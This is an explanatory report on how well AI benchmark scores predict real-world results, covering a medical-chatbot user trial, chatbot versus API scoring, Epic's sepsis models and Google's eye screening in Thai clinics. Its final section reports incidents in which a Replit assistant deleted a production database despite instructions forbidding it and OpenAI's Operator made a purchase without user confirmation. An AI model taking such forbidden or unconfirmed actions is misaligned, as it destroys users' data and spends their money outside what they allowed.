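A benchmark gives a model a complete, fixed request, whereas users leave things out, misread the reply and ask again. To find out how much this matters, researchers can score the same model in a standard test and in conditions closer to use. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains why the two scores can differ. A benchmark sends every model the same prompts, but in use a model's replies affect what the person types next, so two models end up with different prompts. Simulated users produce another set of prompts, which may resemble neither the benchmark's nor those of real users.

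### Estimating predictive validity

To estimate how well a test predicts results in use, a researcher needs several systems, a test score for each, and a later outcome for each, such as the share of customers' requests that went wrong. The usual summary is the correlation between scores and outcomes. Many AI studies use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares only the order of the systems. If there are no ties:

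ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

How well a test ranks agents is a poor guide to how well it predicts their failure rates. Suppose three airline agents fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of test requests, and on 10%, 20% and 30% of customers' requests. The rank correlation, ρ, is 1, but every agent fails ten times as often with customers as in the test. Now suppose they fail on 2.2%, 2.1% and 2.0% of customers' requests instead. ρ is −1, yet each agent's failure rate with customers is within 1.2 percentage points of its rate in the test.

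An airline that has already decided to install one of the three agents needs the ranking. An airline that is deciding whether to let any agent issue refunds needs the failure rate. To check the rates, a researcher can report the average gap between the test's failure rate and the actual one, or fit a line:

failure rate in use = a + b × failure rate in the test

The test's failure rate can be used as a forecast without correction only if a is close to 0 and b is close to 1. In the first example, a is 0 and b is 10, so an airline could correct the forecast by multiplying it by ten, but only after someone had collected the field data.

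A correlation based on only a few systems is also imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r across n systems comes from converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both results back. If the observed r is 0.7, ruling out a true correlation below 0.5 takes about 41 systems. The studies below compare between 2 and 20 systems.

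A competition for industrial maintenance agents shows that rankings and scores can diverge. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) compared teams' scores on 11 public tasks with their scores on 11 hidden tasks, which involved unfamiliar types of equipment. Teams improved how an agent plans its work in the planning track and how it carries out a fixed plan in the execution track.

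| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, teams that did better on the public tasks tended to do better on the hidden ones, but the average score fell by 11.3 points. In execution, the average hardly changed, but the public leader fell from 73 to 45 and two other teams rose from 45 to 64. The public and hidden averages can therefore match even when public scores poorly predict how each system will do.

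Patel and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. With 11 tasks, a drop from 73 to 45 means completing 5 tasks instead of 8, and chance can easily move the score of an agent with a 55% success rate by 15 points. With 13 teams, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The hidden tasks are also a test, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown how the agents would perform in a factory.

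### Medical advice for the public

The most thorough comparison of test scores with results among people is a randomised trial from the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants imagined that it had happened at home, then chose what kind of care to seek, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that might be relevant.

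Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant got credit for naming any condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

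| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more than people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |

About two-thirds of the participants who used a model failed to identify a relevant condition, although a hospital that looked only at the models' own scores would have expected almost all of them to succeed. The gap between the models' scores and the participants' results was much smaller for the level of care, partly because the models themselves were mediocre at that task.

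The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if 33% of the people using models succeeded, about 46% of the control group did. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) propose measuring a system's utility as the change it makes in a person's ability to reach a goal. By that standard, the models made no detectable difference to the choice of care and made people worse at identifying conditions, compared with ordinary searching rather than with no help at all.

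### Where the right answers were lost

The transcripts show two points where correct information was lost. First, the models suggested a relevant condition less often in conversation than when tested alone.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

One reason is that people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

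The second loss came when participants chose their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Inconsistent answers, which the repeated-run experiments measured on fixed prompts, also caused harm in this trial. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A benchmark that used only one of these wordings would have recorded a pass or a failure depending on which one its designers chose.

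The table also shows that the test of the models alone was unfairly easy. The models received a full description written by doctors, including the patient's history, while a real patient has to work out which symptoms to mention. The two results therefore differ partly because the tasks differ. This is still a flaw in the benchmark as a forecast, because anyone who uses its score to predict results among patients is treating the two tasks as the same.

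### Did medical benchmarks or simulated patients predict the result?

Bean and colleagues tested whether two cheaper methods could substitute for a trial with users. The first was MedQA, a widely used collection of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' success in the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for humans. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. Across models and scenarios, accuracy on the questions was largely uncorrelated with users' success.

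Some of that lack of correlation is due to noise. The tinnitus scenario had only 6 matching questions and the brain haemorrhage scenario had 10. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would typically be off by about 16 points on 6 questions. But noise cannot explain why the models scored higher than their users in 56 of the 60 comparisons.

As a second substitute, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult one of the three models. They ran ten conversations for each model and scenario. The simulated patients did much better than people at naming conditions, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

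For the level of care, the simulated results were weakly related to the real ones. The researchers fitted a line for each model, and the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 for Command R+. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point rise in the simulated success rate goes with a 10-point rise in the real one. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results did not predict the real ones.

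A simulation can have a low slope and still identify difficult scenarios. Suppose 60% of people choose the right care in every scenario where the simulated patients always succeed, and 27% do in every scenario where the simulated patients always fail. The slope is only 0.33, but the simulation has sorted the scenarios perfectly. So despite the weak relationship for the level of care, the simulation might help a developer decide which scenarios to test with people first.

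Both checks measure whether a test predicts which scenarios people will get wrong. They don't show whether people do better with a model that has a higher benchmark score, which would take many more than three models to establish. Command R+ was the least likely of the three to name a relevant condition when tested alone and the most likely to mention one in conversation with users, but this is weak evidence. With three models, ρ can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and two rankings match by chance one time in six.

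### How far the trial's results extend

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now far behind the best available, so the 34.5% figure should not be used as a forecast for current models. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would do better. Higher scores alone would not be enough, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. A newer model could still help people more if it asked about missing symptoms or made its main suggestion clearer.

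The participants were also not ill, so they had no pain or fear to deal with and less reason to keep asking questions than someone with a real emergency. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which an ordinary web search may work unusually well. These differences could move the results in either direction.

The trial is strong evidence against approving a medical chatbot for the public on exam scores alone, but weaker evidence about systems that take their input from a database and act without a conversation, because most of the drop in performance came from the exchange between person and model. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public deployment in healthcare. Paying the trial's 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £2,900, not counting the cost of doctors, staff and software.

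### The same questions through a chatbot

Benchmark scores can also depend on how the model is accessed, even when no user is involved. Testers usually send requests directly to the model through its API (application programming interface). Most people instead use a chatbot website, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions through APIs and chatbot interfaces. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026, and asked each question five times in a fresh chat. To keep the comparison fair, they submitted each question through both channels within seconds and turned off memory and, where possible, web search.

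Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average through the chatbot than through the API, with a standard error of 1.1 points. All seven systems did worse, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. For a system with 95% accuracy, a loss of 3.4 points would raise the error rate from 5% to 8.4%, or by about two-thirds. Consistency was also lower through the chatbot, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

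The differences on some tests were larger than the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower through the chatbot on a test of sycophancy, which measures whether a model sides with whoever is asking. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. In some other cases, the chatbot scored higher.

The seven systems' rankings through the two channels had an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, a general knowledge test where all the scores were between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. The interval formula gives roughly −0.7 to 0.8 for MMLU and 0.75 to 0.99 for AA-Omniscience. Seven systems are therefore enough to show that the AA-Omniscience ranking carried over, but too few to say much about whether the MMLU ranking did.

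The team tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by adding approximate versions of their hidden instructions to the API requests. This removed most of the difference in consistency but almost none of the difference in accuracy. Changing the temperature did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one case.

The main limitation is that companies do not reveal which version of a model answers in the chatbot. If the chatbot used a smaller or older version, the gap would come from the model rather than the software around it. The result is the same for a user, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it. The researchers also used standard benchmark questions and one subscription level per company. They turned off web search and memory, which many people leave on, so the chatbots they tested differed slightly from the ones people use.

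### The same questions from 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, left those personal features on. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to paste prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. They compared these with API replies from the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Nine of the 13 prompts asked for recommendations, and on all nine the replies varied more between users than between API runs. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API runs but in 35% of users' accounts. This is evidence that the API does not reproduce what users see. It does not show that the models failed, because people with different interests may be better served by different recommendations.

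Only four prompts were benchmark questions with right answers, and the researchers chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently. One question got all four possible answers across users' accounts. Four questions chosen this way cannot show how much a benchmark score would fall among users.

The team used ten simulated users to estimate the effect on a full benchmark. For each user, they ran 514 MMLU questions and gave the model either an earlier conversation or a description of the user before each question. The scores varied by about as much as the 3.7-point difference between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any ordinary run.

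The paper infers that personalisation could completely reorder such a leaderboard. It could for individual users, but a company with thousands of users cares more about average scores. The order of those averages would change only if personalisation lowered some models' scores more than others'. Personalisation may also not be the only cause of the field results, because Wang, Baumann and colleagues found differences between chatbots and APIs even with the personal features turned off.

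### Provider and harness

Even two API scores for the same model may not be comparable. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs its own benchmark tests, traces the differences to choices at each stage of testing. Changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. By contrast, the average pass rates of ShellBench's five harnesses differed by just over 2 points.

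For open models, which any company can run, the choice of provider mattered most. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short, and others refused requests because they were too busy. It counted these errors as wrong answers in this comparison, though it does not do so in its regular testing.

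Whether failed requests should count depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how much science a model has learned should repeat them. For a clinic, a request that gets no reply is a failure in the engineering sense, whoever caused it, because the system did not perform as required. The computer that runs the test can cause similar failures. Anthropic explains that if a test environment has no spare memory, a momentary spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

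Some variation in scores is due to chance. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The benchmark has 198 questions, so chance alone typically moves a score by about 3 points.

### Scores that carried over

Epoch AI found closer agreement when it checked the GPQA Diamond scores published for eight companies' models against its own runs. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but across all eight models the published scores averaged less than 1 point higher. A buyer can therefore put some trust in published scores on this test, although the check could have missed exaggerations of a few points.

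This agreement is reliability in the psychometric sense, and doesn't show that the test predicts anything other than its own results. The AA-Omniscience result shows a little more, because the ranking held when testing moved from the API to the product that people use. The planning track of the maintenance competition adds a different kind of evidence, since its ranking partly held when the tasks changed.

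As with image classifiers, rankings tended to carry over best when the systems differed widely in ability. An airline could reasonably use a benchmark to eliminate the weakest agents, then run a trial with customers to choose among the rest. It would still need the trial to measure how often the chosen agent fails, because none of these comparisons measured outcomes for customers or patients.

### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

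Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose that leaderboards for agents stop ranking by average score. They define predictive validity as the correlation between a system's rank on the benchmark and its rank on other tasks, and suggest three tests of increasing difficulty:

1. Rank the agents on part of a benchmark and check the ranking on the rest.
2. Rank them on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and check the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
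3. Reword the tasks, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, and check whether the ranking changes.

They would then give each agent a score:

PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in its rank across the tests) − γ × (spread of its scores across tasks)

The weights α, β and γ would be the values that best predict the rankings in the second and third tests. The spread is the interquartile range, the difference between the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list.

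The name is confusing, because predictive validity is a property of a test and this formula scores an agent. The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well and keep the same rank under changed conditions. Its last term can also behave oddly when each task is either passed or failed. The interquartile range is then 0 for an agent that passes 80% of tasks, 1 for an agent that passes 70%, and 0 for an agent that passes 20%, so the formula would lower the second agent's score for its spread but not the third's.

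The proposal includes predictions whose failure its supporters would accept as refuting it. This is unusual and useful, but some of the predictions are too easy to satisfy. One is that the top ten agents under the new score will differ from the top ten by average score, with an overlap below 0.85. The overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists differ by a single agent, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so one change is enough. Another prediction is that rank correlations will be below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. With 13 or 20 agents and few tasks, noise could produce such correlations even if the agents' true ranks never changed.

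The data so far are limited. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports no new experiments and does not set values for the weights. Its main evidence on rankings is the maintenance competition, which has the same first author and uses the same benchmark. It also cites an analysis of six other agent benchmarks, whose rankings correlated with one another at 0.32 to 0.85. In addition, it cites 14 implementation studies, most of them unpublished.

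One of the studies it cites tested conditions closer to real use. When researchers replaced precise maintenance requests with vague ones like those equipment operators write, the success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. This is direct evidence that clearly worded requests can make an agent look more dependable than operators would find it. But the study measured a failure rate, which a ranking by the proposed score would not report.

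Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often operators override an agent, how many alarms are false, or whether incidents become less frequent. Until a company compares the rankings with such records, a first place in all three tests is evidence only that an agent does well on other versions of the same benchmark.

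## Records and incidents from deployed systems

Hospitals are among the few places where researchers can compare a system's test scores with its results after installation. Hospitals keep records on every patient, including those for whom a model raised no alarm, so researchers can count both missed cases and false alarms and calculate rates for each. Public reports of failures by AI agents usually lack the totals needed to calculate such rates.

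### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, which is within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare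 IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Most of the correct alerts added little, because only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics on time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

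### Why the two figures differed

The two evaluations defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Billing practices vary between hospitals. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition was of little clinical use, but he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

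The model also used antibiotics as an input, and an antibiotic order can be a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. Suppose doctors have ordered antibiotics for half of the patients with sepsis, and the model ranks these patients above 95% of those without sepsis but ranks the other half above only 62%. The overall AUROC is then about 0.79, within Epic's range, but it is 0.62 for the patients the doctors missed.

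The model failed at discrimination, for which AUROC is the standard measure. Epic could have found the problem before release by calculating AUROC with a clinical definition of sepsis and only scores from before treatment. AUROC alone would not have been enough to predict how many false alarms staff would receive, because that also depends on the alert threshold and how common sepsis is.

Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected outside evaluations of Epic's models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Across nine hospitals in one network, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest in the two hospitals with the most sepsis, and its correlation with the sepsis rate was about −0.80. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital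 factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Even an accurate average from other hospitals would not have reliably predicted the model's performance at a hospital with many such patients.

### What the second version changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, and each hospital can train it on its own records. It also uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage.

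*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

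The second version did better at all four health systems. This time the outside results roughly matched or exceeded the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for this version. The study cannot show which change helped most, because all four trained the model on their own data. It also did not examine whether fewer patients died.

To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could alert at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, or get far more false alarms.

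Even the new version produces mostly false alarms, because sepsis is rare. If the model flags a share s of the patients with sepsis and a share f of those without, and a share p of all patients have sepsis, then:

share of alerts that are correct = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. At one threshold, the model flagged 82.4% of patients with sepsis and 19.3% of those without. Because 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, about 11% of the alerts were correct. If 20% had had sepsis, 52% of the alerts would have been correct at the same rates. A developer who tests on data with a higher share of sepsis cases can therefore report a much higher percentage of correct alerts than a hospital will see.

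### Which patients the score covers

The 60% detection rate also leaves out some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, since those scores were unreliable. They excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour, which removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 69.9%).

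Including many healthy patients can inflate the AUROC. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. A very ill patient and someone with a sprained ankle are easy to rank. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The second figure is more useful to doctors on the wards, who never see the patients who went home.

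In the same study, AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Calibration error was lowest under Sepsis-3, at 0.05. Even so, Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so clinicians should treat the scores as a ranking.

### Models whose test scores carried over

Epic also sells models that predict other events, and some of them did about as well in outside studies as in the company's own tests. The table gives the AUROC that Epic reported and the average from those studies, which Patel, Crusco and colleagues collected.

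| What the model predicts | Epic | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Judging predictive validity requires comparisons like this one. With the midpoint of Epic's range for sepsis, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.72, and the outside figures are eight points lower on average. With only six models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.22 to 0.97, which is too wide for a firm conclusion. The models also predict different events, and the correlation partly reflects that some events are easier to predict than others. It therefore does not show that a hospital could use vendors' scores to choose between two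 sepsis models.

The deterioration model's performance may have carried over partly because it predicts unplanned transfers to intensive care or deaths on the ward, which hospitals record whatever their billing habits. But a clear outcome is not enough, because missed appointments are just as easy to record and the model that predicts them lost 15 points.

The choice of patients explains some of the other gaps. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model covered only people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 older adults and found 0.82. A model that works partly by separating seriously ill people from everyone else will do worse when everyone in the study is seriously ill. Even in the largest study, the AUROC was 0.07 below Epic's figure.

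Patel, Crusco and colleagues write that three of the models, including the readmission model, fell clearly below Epic's figures. The evidence of a shortfall is weak for the readmission model, since Epic's interval starts at 0.73, where the outside interval ends. The researchers also warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the true gaps larger than those in the table.

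A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly at one hospital. The deterioration model's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across 15 groups of patients, and the lowest figure came from a study of 500 people with COVID-19. Patel, Crusco and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

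Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can often prevent the blindness if they find the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Google developed a classifier to detect the damage in photographs of the eye.

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested a deep learning system on about 25,000 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019). The system detected 96.8% of the images with at least moderate diabetic retinopathy, while the programme's graders detected 73.4%. It wrongly flagged 4.4% of the other images, compared with 2.0% for the graders.

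These figures were probably too high for both. The specialists who decided the right answers mainly reviewed images on which the classifier and the graders disagreed, so a case that both had missed would usually count as healthy. To estimate the effect, the specialists also reviewed a random 5% of the images on which the two had agreed. After this correction, the classifier's detection rate fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%. The classifier was still about 25 points ahead, but its estimated miss rate was about four times as high as before.

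The test also left out 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the graders, the classifier or both rated them too poor to judge. Clinics still have to do something for patients with such images. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out may have made the classifier look better.

### What happened in the clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses, who thought these trips were unnecessary, lost time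 retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections also caused queues because the system had to upload each image. One nurse reported that her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

If the system rejects a fifth of images, and each rejection is independent of the others, 36% of patients with two photographs will have at least one rejected. Poor light usually affects the photographs of both eyes, so the true share was probably lower. The system's benefit depends on whether those patients go to the second appointment. If 100 people have the disease and the system gives no result for 20 of them but detects 90% of the rest, it finds 72 cases. If half of the other 20 see a specialist who detects the disease, the total is 82.

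The classifier flagged unsuitable images as its designers intended, which is the purpose of out-of-distribution detection, but it failed in practice because it often gave no result under the clinics' actual conditions. The share of rejected images could have revealed this problem, which accuracy on usable images could not measure. The 15% in the earlier test was a warning, although it included images that only the human graders had rejected. A trial with a few nurses using their usual cameras would have given a better estimate of the rejection rate and exposed the slow connections.

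During the study, the team began having specialists review rejected images together with the patient's records, instead of sending every patient with a rejected image to an eye doctor (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This avoided some unnecessary trips without any change to the classifier.

The diabetic retinopathy classifier remained accurate in use with 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, where specialists checked every image as a precaution (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*).

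| Disease that threatens sight | Classifier | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 95.4% | 95.5% |

On the closest comparable task with stored images, the classifier had detected 93.6% of cases and correctly cleared 98.2% of the rest. The comparison is inexact because the first study counted images and the second counted patients, but the later results suggest that accuracy on Thai images carried over well to Thai clinics. The stored images came from the same national programme's cameras and patients, so conditions changed less between test and use than they would have with images from another country.

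The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients to a specialist, for reasons that included eye disease, poor eyesight and unusable photographs. A health ministry could not have predicted from the classifier's accuracy alone how many specialist appointments it would need.

### Changes after installation

A model can also get worse after it enters use, a change called drift. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift by calculating the sepsis model's AUROC for each week from March to August 2024, and found none.

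This is good evidence against a sudden collapse but weaker evidence against a slow decline. The hospitals had about 240 sepsis cases a week, so chance alone would typically move the weekly AUROC by more than one percentage point. The 24 weeks of data also can't show what happens over several years.

AUROC also cannot detect drift that leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. If a new blood-testing machine raised every patient's score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but many more patients would cross the alert threshold. A hospital therefore also needs to track the number of alerts and the share that are correct.

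Records become harder to interpret once staff act on a model's alerts. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would develop sepsis without treatment. If early treatment prevents 30 of those cases, the records show 20 correct alerts and 80 false alarms, so the model's success rate appears to be 20% when it was actually 50%.

The opposite error can also occur, with a false alarm entering the records as a case of sepsis. An alert may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, which Sepsis-3 counts as evidence of suspected infection. If the patient has organ damage from another cause, the case can then meet the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues considered this possibility and found that sepsis rates did not change significantly when hospitals switched to the new version. That makes a large effect less likely, but the two errors could have partly cancelled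 out, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by hiding the scores from clinicians. A hospital can do this before it starts using a model, but doing it afterwards would mean withholding possibly useful alerts about some patients.

Continued checking is simpler in eye screening. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of automated grading in England, in which people assess every image that the software flags and a random 10% of those it clears. If the software clears 10,000 patients and the graders find 5 missed cases among the 1,000 they check, about 50 of the 10,000 probably have undetected disease. The 95% interval runs from about 16 to 117, but repeated checks would narrow it and could reveal a rising rate of missed cases. This works because the software's result does not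 change the photograph, whereas an early sepsis alert can change the outcome it predicts.

### Three incidents with agents and chatbots

Agents and chatbots have few records of this kind, so much of the public evidence about their failures consists of individual incidents. Rabanser and colleagues mention three:

- An AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a production database, which holds the data that a live service depends on. Its instructions had forbidden this.
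- Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.
- A New York City government chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law.

The first two are failures of rule compliance, and the first also scores badly on severity of harm. The chatbot failed mainly on accuracy. Its operators could have looked for such errors before release by asking it common legal questions and having a lawyer check the answers.

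A compliance test might not have caught the other two. Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule in one run out of 1,000. A test of 26 tasks with five runs each, like the airline test that Rabanser and colleagues used, has about a 12% chance of including such a run. The chance is lower if some tasks give the agent no opportunity to break the rule, and repeating a test will never reveal that an agent deletes databases if the test doesn't give it access to one.

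Rabanser and colleagues write that these systems were judged capable in internal assessments before they failed, but give no scores from those assessments. The incidents therefore do not show whether a better score would have meant a lower risk of failure.

### What an incident can prove

An incident report is like a case report in medicine, in which a doctor describes one patient's reaction to a drug. An accurate report shows that the reaction can happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the patients who took the drug without harm.

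The deletion of the database shows that a written instruction is not always enough to stop an agent. Engineers can act on this without knowing the failure rate. They can, for example, deny the agent permission to delete anything and keep a backup it cannot reach, which is little trouble compared with losing the data.

Deciding whether to use the agent at all usually requires an estimate of its failure rate. If exactly one failure occurred in 1,000 comparable runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. With exactly one failure in a million comparable runs, the interval is about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. The same incident could come from either case, so nobody can tell which interval applies without knowing the number of runs.

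Counting more incidents does not solve this, because the number of runs is still missing. The known failures are only those someone noticed and reported. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but a shopkeeper may follow bad legal advice for years without finding out it was wrong. Journalists are also more likely to cover a failure at a famous company than the same failure at an obscure one.

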